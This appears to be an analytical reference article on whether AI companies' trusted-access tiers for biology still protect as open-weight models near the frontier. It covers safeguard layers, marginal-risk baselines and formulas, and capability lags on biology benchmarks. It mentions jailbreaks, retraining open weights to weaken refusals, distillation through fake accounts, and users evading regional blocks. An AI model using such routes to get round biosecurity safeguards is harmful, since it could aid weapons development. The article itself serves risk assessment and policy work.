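# Do trusted-access tiers for biology still protect when open-weight models come close to the frontier?

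## What trusted-access tiers withhold and why open-weight models matter to them

Under a trusted-access tier, an AI company gives vetted people or institutions help that it blocks for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such tiers for biology. Their newest models can help a drug developer plan experiments and interpret genomic data, and some of that help would also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the danger as malicious people misusing AI systems that they can access legitimately. With a tier, a company tries to keep such help from those people while still giving it to scientists.

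All of this presupposes that the company controls who uses the model. For many models nobody does.

### Closed and open-weight models

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The file stays on the company's computers and every request passes through them, so the company can filter requests, log them and cut off users. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Once people have copied the file, the developer cannot recall it, no matter what people later discover the model can do.

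A second distinction is between general language models and biological design models. Anthropic explained in September 2025 that general models learn biology incidentally, because their training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions about it. They can answer a question in words, troubleshoot an experiment or write the code for an analysis. Biological design models are much narrower. Developers train them on biological data such as protein or genome sequences, and researchers use them to predict or design molecules. Evo 2, which works on DNA, and ProGen2, which works on proteins, are free to download. A design model can propose a protein that should bind to a given target, but it will not explain to a beginner which proposals are worth testing or how to test them.

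The general model can supply some of that missing skill. Anthropic reports in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September 2026 announcement of two new models, that it gave one of them open-source protein design and folding tools and had it design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target and are a common starting point for drugs. Two outside organisations tested designs for 12 targets in the laboratory, and nearly half of the designs worked. The typical success rate in the field is 10–15%.

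Running such tools has been expensive. In an earlier protein-design project, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal general-purpose model took just under four weeks to make more than 30 open-source design and prediction models run about four times faster on average, and that the company is publishing the improved code. The specialised tools are therefore already public and getting cheaper to run, but Anthropic still controls the general-purpose model that can operate them skilfully.

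### The layers of a public restriction

The public restriction stops unvetted users from getting certain biology help from a closed model. It usually consists of several layered safeguards, because each one lets through some requests it should block.

The innermost safeguard is training, in which developers reward the model for declining certain requests until it normally declines them. This costs almost nothing to run, but users keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway.

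Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what users ask the model for and what it produces. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds them for Claude Fable, its strongest model on general sale. Staff write rules separating permitted from blocked content, prepare training examples from those rules, and train the classifier on the examples. Because a classifier can mistake harmful content for harmless and the reverse, Anthropic also has it catch some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

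When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, a capable model with less biological ability, and the user gets that model's answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Account monitoring covers what the other layers miss because it looks at a user's whole pattern of work. In biology, a single request can look legitimate and still belong to a dangerous project. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one such case, in which requests reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with military ties. The case comes from a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, counts five cases in the report, involving users who got round regional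 blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic cut off the accounts. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that it also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks and stolen logins.

Of these layers, only the trained refusals are part of the file that an open-weight developer publishes, and anyone with the file can retrain the model to weaken them. The developer may also publish a classifier, but users don't have to turn it on. Fallback and monitoring require a company between the user and the model, which a downloaded model doesn't have.

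### The block and the exceptions to it

The block on the public model provides protection that is easily credited to the trusted-access tier. Anthropic's product names make the two easy to tell apart. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 carries the public restriction and is on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users. If an attacker wants help with virology and cannot get it, Fable's safeguards stopped them, and they would have done so even if Mythos did not exist.

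By itself, a tier adds a little risk, because each approved organisation brings more accounts that somebody could steal or an insider could abuse. To limit this risk, OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for its life-sciences model, requires organisations to have controls against insider misuse, protect accounts from compromise, and promptly remove access from people who no longer need it.

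A trusted-access tier can improve safety indirectly, mostly by making it easier for a company to keep biology queries blocked for the public. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (August 2026), Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists but told those in biology and chemistry that they would stay on the weaker Opus models for now. OpenAI likewise concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. A company probably cannot resist pressure for long from the customers who stand to gain most from the model. A tier lets it give them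 access without loosening the block for the whole public, which would otherwise be the obvious way to satisfy them.

The tier also gives the stronger tool to people working on defence, such as the vetted biodefence teams whose access OpenAI pays for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. That benefit remains even if the block prevents very little, whereas making the restriction tolerable is useful only if the restriction itself is useful.

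### Which requests a tier changes

The companies refuse some biology requests from everyone, including verified scientists. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits all users from designing, producing or acquiring biological weapons, and from modifying an agent to adjust properties such as its lethality, transmissibility or resistance to medical countermeasures. OpenAI's special access programme keeps the equivalent block in place for its approved institutions.

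Everyone can get answers to other requests, such as what a blood test result means, what a set of symptoms might indicate, or how a cell copies its DNA. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the very broad classifier that Fable 5 launched with, so everyone can now get help with much clinical work too.

The remaining difficult requests are dual-use, and Anthropic gives virology, toxicology and molecular design as examples. Useful and harmful projects in these fields share many steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A vaccine maker and someone intending harm might word a request for help with such work identically.

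*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for tiers on the grounds that the harm from a grey-zone request depends on who is asking and why, which a safety system can't determine from the text alone. Such a system will therefore refuse some legitimate users and help some bad ones, and making it stricter or looser trades one error for the other. Verification supplies the missing facts, so the system can in principle get both cases right. But identity is much easier to verify than purpose. The scientists in Anthropic's September report really were scientists, so confirming their profession would not have established their purpose.

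A trusted-access tier affects only dual-use requests. It withholds professional research assistance from the public, and most of that assistance would have gone to people with ordinary professional reasons for wanting it. The dispute over tiers is therefore not about whether a company should give out weapon designs or help with homework.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

OpenAI's Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed responses in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks weaponisation, applies its usage policies and monitors for abuse.

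The larger effort is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for life-sciences research. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for qualified enterprise customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026), sets three conditions: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper governance and safety oversight, and access restricted to approved users in a secure environment. The person who applies also goes through a government ID check.

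OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two grades of approval. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the older 5.5 model and has stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery approval must pass a further review to get Research approval. Laboratories at American universities have a separate route to approval, and one lab's approval does not extend to the rest of its university.

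By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some customers from its classifiers after manually checking that the organisation was legitimate, complied with company policy and had decent information security. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, introduced in September 2026, makes this process more formal and has a standard and a high-risk authorisation. The programme covers Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful model classes. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research and development in biology, while all other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the Mythos part with the US government, and at first only some American organisations could use that model.

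By November Anthropic was offering the next version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations through the same programme. Anthropic keeps data from its use for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same page reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new protein binders, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. On that task at least, Anthropic's strongest class of model is only slightly better than the next, and the safeguards limit an unverified user more than the weaker model does.

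The two companies also withhold somewhat different things. Mythos is Fable with fewer restrictions, so Anthropic's tier unlocks abilities that the public model already has, and a good enough jailbreak of Fable would expose them. GPT-Rosalind is a separate model with extra training in biology, so a jailbreak of ordinary ChatGPT would not give access to it. At launch, though, it beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on only 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of practical research skills.

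### What a download changes

Anthropic blocked biology on Fable 5 because, in its own assessments, the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". This argument rests mostly on the capabilities being unavailable elsewhere, which depends as much on Fable's competitors as on Fable and can stop being true without Anthropic changing anything.

Closed models may help open-weight models come close to the frontier through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Anthropic says people have done this to its models on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. It has strengthened its defences, partly because whoever distils a model can release the result without adequate safeguards.

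Someone blocked by Fable's classifier can download an open-weight model, pair it with free design tools, and work where no company can see them. They don't have to defeat the classifier, steal a login or talk their way into a verification programme. Today's open-weight models may be too far behind to help much, or the person may lack the skill to use them well. But if a downloadable model gives similar help, it is unclear what the block still prevents.

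## Choosing the baseline and calculating what a tier prevents

How much a tier prevents depends on whether a blocked person goes back to web searches or downloads an open-weight model. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk that a model or an access decision adds beyond what people could already do. The baseline is the alternative they measure it against. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether to restrict it if one uses web search as the baseline and the other uses the latest open-weight model.

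### Where marginal-risk reasoning comes from

The idea became prominent in AI policy in 2024, during an argument over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk those models add to what closed models and older technology already pose. One of their examples came from biology, where earlier researchers had shown that an open-weight language model could produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But people could already find such information on the internet, so its accuracy didn't show that the model had made anyone more dangerous.

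Kapoor and colleagues judged six of seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, to be incomplete. The biosecurity analysis, for instance, left out how much risk already existed. They added that an incomplete analysis was not enough on its own to establish that open-weight models had increased the risk, though it was not necessarily flawed.

The US government took the same approach that summer. An executive order had required the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), produced *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. Open-weight models must pose more of the risk than closed models do, and more than other technology does, such as a search engine.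 The risk must also come from future releases, beyond what is already posed by the weights people can download.

NTIA conceded that the evidence was seldom enough to determine whether a risk met all three. Researchers mostly study released models, which provides a baseline but cannot measure the effect of an unreleased one. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that marginal risks and benefits are "extremely difficult" to quantify. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter, NTIA advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights.

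Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They present marginal risk as one possible way to assess open-weight releases, but give two warnings. A system's effect on risk once people are using it is hard to estimate because it depends so much on context. And small increases from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looked acceptable at the time. The glossary defines marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. This leaves open the most important choice, which is whether to measure the increase against existing models or against other technologies.

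### Applying the framework to an access decision

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling in computer security. They designed it for the release of an open-weight model, usually against a baseline that includes closed models. The same six steps also work for a trusted-access tier, where a company is deciding who may use a closed model and the baseline includes open-weight models.

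1. Identify the threat. This means naming the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. "Bioweapons" is too broad, because a beginner and a trained virologist would gain different things from the same model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that developers routinely leave such assumptions implicit, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes, among them prior knowledge, money and the time they have.
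2. Establish the existing risk. For an access decision, this is the danger from people who have everything except the closed model. They have the web, and they have whatever weights are already public.
3. List the existing defences. Some have nothing to do with AI companies, such as screening of DNA orders and controls on laboratory materials.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The useful evidence compares a person who has the closed model with a similar person who has the alternative. A high score for the closed model, taken alone, leaves the comparison unmade.
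5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. A company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model next week, but not on a download.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any forecast of how models and their running costs will change.

A company with a tier must decide whether to restrict public access and whom to admit to the tier, and the steps apply to both decisions. For the restriction, the company compares the public with and without the model's help. For admission, it compares an applicant inside the tier with the same applicant outside it. If a malicious employee of an approved company could get nearly the same help from a downloaded model, admitting that company adds little risk. An open-weight model close to the frontier therefore lowers both the value of restricting public access and the risk of admitting applicants.

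### Three baselines for the same block

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a biological attack, which is far more than in reality but keeps the arithmetic simple. With unrestricted help from a frontier model, each has a 4% chance of success, so 40 succeed. The company then restricts biology help, which blocks 900 of the 1,000 from getting it. Of the 100 who get round the restriction, 4 succeed. The next step is to work out how many of the 900 succeed without that help.

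If they have only the web and textbooks, and each has a 1% chance of success, nine succeed. That brings the total to 13, so the block has prevented 27 of the original 40 successes, or 67.5%. Access to only the web and textbooks is the traditional baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes first estimating each step of an attack without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, and then adding the models' contribution. Tests of how much a model helps people with biology also usually compare it with internet search.

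A major advantage of this baseline is that it doesn't change. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call it a pre-AI baseline and suggest, as an example, fixing it at 2023 technology. But it is out of date as a description of what a blocked person can do today, because that person isn't limited to the web. Anthropic's fallback even gives some blocked people a little AI help without their having to look elsewhere.

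Next, suppose all 900 download the best open-weight model and each has a 3% chance of succeeding with it. Then 27 of them succeed, the total is 31, and the block has prevented 9 successes, or 22.5%. Alaga and Chen call this kind of comparison a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers can measure at least the capability side of this baseline, as OpenAI did when it compared its open-weight gpt-oss model with closed and downloadable rivals before release.

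No company can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so this alternative is hard to ignore. But a given person may not be able to run the best one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced people. Assuming that everyone a tier blocks will switch to the strongest open-weight model therefore understates how much the tier prevents.

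Finally, suppose the 900 turn to a rival's equally capable closed model, whose safeguards stop only half of them. The 450 who get through succeed 4% of the time. The other 450 fall back on the open-weight model and succeed 3% of the time. Averaged over many years, that gives 31.5 successes among the 900 and 35.5 in all. The block has prevented 4.5 of the 40 successes expected without it, or about 11%.

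A closed model with weak safeguards can make a block less effective than an open-weight model does. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer and recommended examining how good their defences are. Bengio and colleagues report that approaches to technical safeguards vary widely between developers.

Still, a rival's weak safeguards are a poor basis for a lasting decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can roll back a closed model very quickly. The rival might fix its safeguards the month after a competitor cites them as a reason to relax its own. An outsider may also misjudge them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies keep some of their safeguards secret and appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even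 their own. The rival's monitoring might also catch the person who switches to its model.

The same block prevented 67.5%, 22.5% and 11% of the successes in the three cases. Companies do not reliably disclose which baseline they use. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying one, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports the same lack of a common standard. Readers can learn very little from a statement that a model adds little risk unless they know what the company compared it with.

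### A formula for what the block prevents

Some of the 900 would find a good open-weight model and get it working, and others would struggle on without AI. The following formula allows for this mixture. It is this reference's own illustration, not an established method.

harm prevented = A × g × [qF − (w × qO + (1 − w) × q0)] × H

A is the number of attempts per year, and g is the share of them that the block stops. H is the average harm from a successful attempt. An attempt's chance of success is qF with the frontier model, qO with the open-weight model and q0 with no AI help. The switching share, w, is the fraction of blocked people who then use an open-weight model effectively.

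The part in round brackets is the average chance of success among blocked people, including both those who have switched and those who have not. Subtracting it from qF gives the average reduction in a blocked person's chance of success. Multiplying by A × g, the number of people blocked, gives the number of successful attacks prevented, and multiplying that by H gives the harm prevented.

Rearranging the square brackets makes the logic easier to see:

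w × (qF − qO) + (1 − w) × (qF − q0)

Blocked users who switch to an open-weight model lose only the gap between it and the frontier model, qF − qO, while those who don't switch lose everything the frontier model would have given them. As open-weight models catch up, that gap shrinks towards zero, and the block's remaining effect comes from people who fail to switch.

This example uses the same invented inputs as before (g = 0.9, q0 = 1% and qF = 4%). The table shows the fall in successful attacks compared with leaving the frontier model unrestricted.

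| Chance of success with the open-weight model | Nobody switches (w = 0) | Half switch (w = 0.5) | Everyone switches (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| qO = 3%, behind the frontier | 67.5% | 45% | 22.5% |
| qO = 4%, parity | 67.5% | about 34% | 0% |

To check one cell, suppose qO = 3% and w = 0.5. Half of the blocked people then have a 3% chance and half have a 1% chance, for an average of 2%. The block lowers the chance from 4% to 2% in 90% of attempts. Averaged over all attempts, that is a reduction of 1.8 percentage points, or 45% of the original 4%.

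At parity, the block prevents nothing if everyone switches to the open-weight model, and about a third of successful attacks if half do. Parity alone therefore doesn't show that a public restriction has become useless. But the restriction then works only when blocked people don't know about the open-weight model, find it too inconvenient or lack the skill to use it, and a company has little control over any of those. With the table's numbers, w, the share of blocked people who switch, matters more than the capability gap. If half of them switch, the open-weight model's rise from 3% to 4% reduces the share of attacks prevented by about 11 percentage points. If the model stays at 3% and the other half switch as well, that share falls by 22.5 points.

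The percentages do not depend on A or H, which are very hard to estimate. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate absolute harm for one scenario, an epidemic that an individual or a very small group starts deliberately. The model has six parameters: the number of people with various kinds of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

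Righetti estimated the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the AI advances in question. The estimate rose to about 1% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added further safeguards. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the coaching and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the top of the range without coaching is higher than the central estimate with it. Six subject experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar medians, with similar uncertainty.

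Part of that uncertainty concerns things that a block does not change, such as the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. This part cancels out when we compare two situations that share it. More generally, Williams and colleagues say that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. But a company still needs the absolute figure. Preventing 22.5% of Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year would very probably justify turning away thousands of scientists, but preventing the same share of a tiny harm might not.

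The formula also makes simplifications that push the answer in different directions. Two of them make it understate what a block prevents. First, it keeps A fixed, although better help might encourage more people to try. Righetti assumes that it would, doubling the share of people without advanced laboratory training who make an attempt. Second, it keeps H fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a frontier model makes attacks worse rather than more likely to succeed. When Righetti's scenario includes AI that helps people discover new viruses, expected deaths rise to 50,000 a year.

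The formula's use of averages has the opposite effect. Someone skilled enough to run a large open-weight model is probably also better than average at laboratory work. If so, switchers account for more than their share of the successes, and the true reduction is smaller than the formula gives.

Another simplification is that qO does not depend on what the company decides. If the company lifts its public restriction, distillation may carry some of the model's biology skill into the next open-weight model. Keeping the restriction might therefore slow the progress of the open-weight models that make it less effective, though no one knows by how much.

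### When the baseline keeps rising

A baseline made of existing models rises whenever someone releases a better one. Suppose a person without AI has a 1% chance of success, and six developers in turn release models that each raise the best available chance by half a percentage point. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and finds only a small increase, but after the sixth release the chance is 4%, four times the chance without AI.

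This is the main objection to marginal-risk reasoning, usually called the boiling frog problem. Alaga and Chen raise it specifically against the post-AI baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* puts it more bluntly, warning that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and that a developer that justifies each open-weight release by pointing to its previous one is on "a slippery slope".

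The forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept of marginal risk as an excuse. Its hypothetical example is a pathogen laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. The existence of other laboratories doing similar work would hardly make that acceptable. A commenter on the post gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 80% with one developer, 96% with two and 99.2% with all three. The last developer can truthfully say that it added only 3.2 percentage points, although its system is exactly as dangerous as the others.

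Open-weight and closed developers can similarly use each other's models as the baseline. Under NTIA's conditions, a risk that closed models pose equally is not a marginal risk of open weights, and a closed developer can reason the same way about open-weight models. If both kinds of model pose the same risk, each side can calculate that its own models add none. NTIA recognized this danger in its method and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe open model.

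A closed developer could reasonably reply that a restriction nobody else matches may have large downsides and prevent very little. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. The published model then remains available even if the more careful company blocks access to its own. In the bottom right-hand cell of the table, the block prevents no attacks, yet a vaccine researcher without trusted access still can't use the best tool, and the formula doesn't include that loss. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their framework, which provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk.

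The reply is stronger the closer the real situation is to that cell. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a company could drop to a competitor's level of protection without increasing misuse. Would-be attackers would have to know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable, noting that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one could be relatively hard. They think the third is unlikely to hold, since one model may be strong where the other is weak. So the reply justifies a low estimate of what an unmatched block prevents, but seldom an estimate of zero.

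Even a correct estimate of zero might not settle who is responsible. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. The formula follows the owners' reasoning because it counts only harm that would not have happened otherwise. It is therefore suitable for predicting the effect of a block, but not for deciding whether a company behaved acceptably.

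The objection and the reply are mostly about different quantities, and both can be right. The total danger that AI has added should be measured against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, while the effect of one company's block should be measured against what blocked people would realistically do now. The block can have a small effect even when the total danger is large. In that case, most of the protection has to come from somewhere else, such as the screening of DNA orders.

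The objection applies most strongly to a developer that publishes weights, because that permanently raises the baseline for everyone. A closed developer that relaxes its public restriction mainly helps the people who would not have switched, and it can reverse the decision. But it also becomes part of the baseline its competitors use, and Williams and colleagues worry that one defector could set off a race to the bottom.

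As a remedy, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposed that companies or regulators set a stable limit for tolerable risk before any marginal-risk analysis, so that they can check each small addition against the same limit. Few have done this in a usable form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it reviewed below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify.

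## Measuring how far open-weight language models trail in biology

How much a block prevents depends partly on qF − qO, the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the frontier model and with an open-weight one. Nobody can measure those chances directly, but researchers can give both models the same test and compare their scores, or measure how long the open-weight model took to catch up. Quoted estimates are usually in months.

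### How to compute a lag

A capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a chosen score and an open-weight model first reaching it.

For example, the lag can be measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The index is published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has a score of 150. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell just short on 7 April 2026 with 149.94. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, passed GPT-5 on 20 April with 151.60. The lag at a score of 150 is therefore 8.4 months, from 7 August 2025 to 20 April 2026.

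Nearby scores in the same table give shorter lags. Kimi K2.5 passed 148 on 27 January 2026, 5.7 months after GPT-5 did. The first closed model to reach 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, five months before K2.6. The lag varies from score to score because companies release new models only every few months, and each release passes several scores at once. A lag measured at a single score therefore depends mostly on when models happened to be released, so a decent estimate averages over many scores.

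Measuring the lag also requires a rule for near misses. Epoch's uncertainty range is about 146 to 158 for GPT-5 and about 145 to 155 for Kimi K2.5, so K2.5 may well have been as good as GPT-5 already. If an analyst counts it as a match, the lag at 150 falls from 8.4 months to 5.7.

The gap can also be measured in points. On the day K2.6 came out, the best closed model in Epoch's table was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, about 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost 8 points, though K2.6 was still exactly five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. The gap in points is closer to the right input for the formula, since it reflects how much better the blocked model is than the downloadable one at a given moment. The gap in months describes how long such a difference has tended to last. If closed models start improving faster, the same lag in months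 will mean a larger difference in ability.

A gap in points is hard to compare between editions of the index, because Epoch AI's estimates for the same model can change. In Epoch's October 2025 figures, OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 and GPT-5 up to 150. By May 2026, GPT-5 was still at 150, but Epoch's estimate for o3 had risen to 147, which halved the gap between them.

### Estimates for AI in general

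Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months and 8 points, and compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, about twice the lag Epoch reports. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Epoch counts an open-weight model as caught up somewhat before it fully matches the frontier model. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) calls Epoch's definition of catching up generous. The worked example above, which required a full match, gave a lag of five to eight months.

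Another 2026 analysis measured the lag using 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. For each benchmark, the analysts set marks at regular intervals, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model passing a mark and an open-weight model passing it. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

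The obvious explanation is that developers train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and that open-weight developers do it more or benefit from it more. But the analysts also mention that hosting could make the private figure too large. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to the Chinese developers and use outside hosts, which sometimes serve a slightly degraded version of the model. The true figure for private tests may be a little under eight to ten months, but I don't expect hosting problems to account for the whole difference.

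Both kinds of figure measure how long open-weight models took to match scores that they have already matched. A score that only closed models have reached does not enter the average until somebody releases an open-weight model that matches it.

The sources disagree even about whether the gap has grown or shrunk. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gap narrowed after January 2025, and leading closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks.

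Cybersecurity is the dangerous capability with the best official measurements. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading open-weight models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill and nearly seven months behind on long, multi-step simulated attacks, so one model can have quite different lags within a single field. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, so they cannot be used to estimate the lag in biology.

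### The biology tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of new biotechnology, produces the most widely used biology tests for judging misuse risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong or produced a puzzling result. Many include images, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the questions often rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. SecureBio left out both openly hazardous material and general molecular biology, so the test covers virology methods useful for both good and harmful projects.

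Each question lists several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others, which makes the test much harder than ordinary multiple choice. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

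Three other SecureBio tests cover related topics. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods. Both use the same format as the VCT. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on very specialised knowledge. The model writes out its answers, and a grader compares them with an expert's marking scheme.

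Closed models have kept improving on the VCT. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for OpenAI's June model, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newest result, about 61%. Experts score 21.6%. OpenAI had switched off its biology classifiers for these tests, so the scores are a reasonable guide to what the models can do without the public restrictions.

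GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by about three points on the VCT and by a modest amount on the HPCT, but did worse on the MBCT and WCB. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed and sees no distinct step up in biological ability. If closed models are levelling off on these tests, open-weight models could match their scores without improving any faster than before.

SecureBio publishes its results on a public dashboard, along with a Bio Capabilities Index that combines several biology tests into one score. SecureBio built the index with the same method as Epoch's general index, so it can be used to calculate lags in the same way for biology alone. However, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score lower than their predecessors because their developers have added safeguards that refuse risky questions. The index can therefore understate the ability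 of a closed model with strong safeguards, which would make the calculated lag too short.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, an article about a test of refusals, puts closed models only around four months ahead of open-weight ones. This is probably a general figure rather than a measurement in biology, because the article gives no biology results to support it and the number matches Epoch's general estimate from May 2026. I would not count it as separate evidence about biology.

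### How open-weight models score on the same tests

The broadest set of open-weight results comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for which the developer Reflection tested 13 open-weight models, including its own Beam, on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The table compares the best open-weight score on each test with SecureBio's results for two closed models.

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Best open-weight score (reported November 2026) |
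|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 52% | 54% | 56% (GLM-5.2), on the text-only questions of a revised version |
| HPCT | 31% | 65% | – | 61% (Beam) |
| MBCT | 33% | 56% | 60% | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| WCB | 14% | 53% | 68% | 48% (Kimi K3) |

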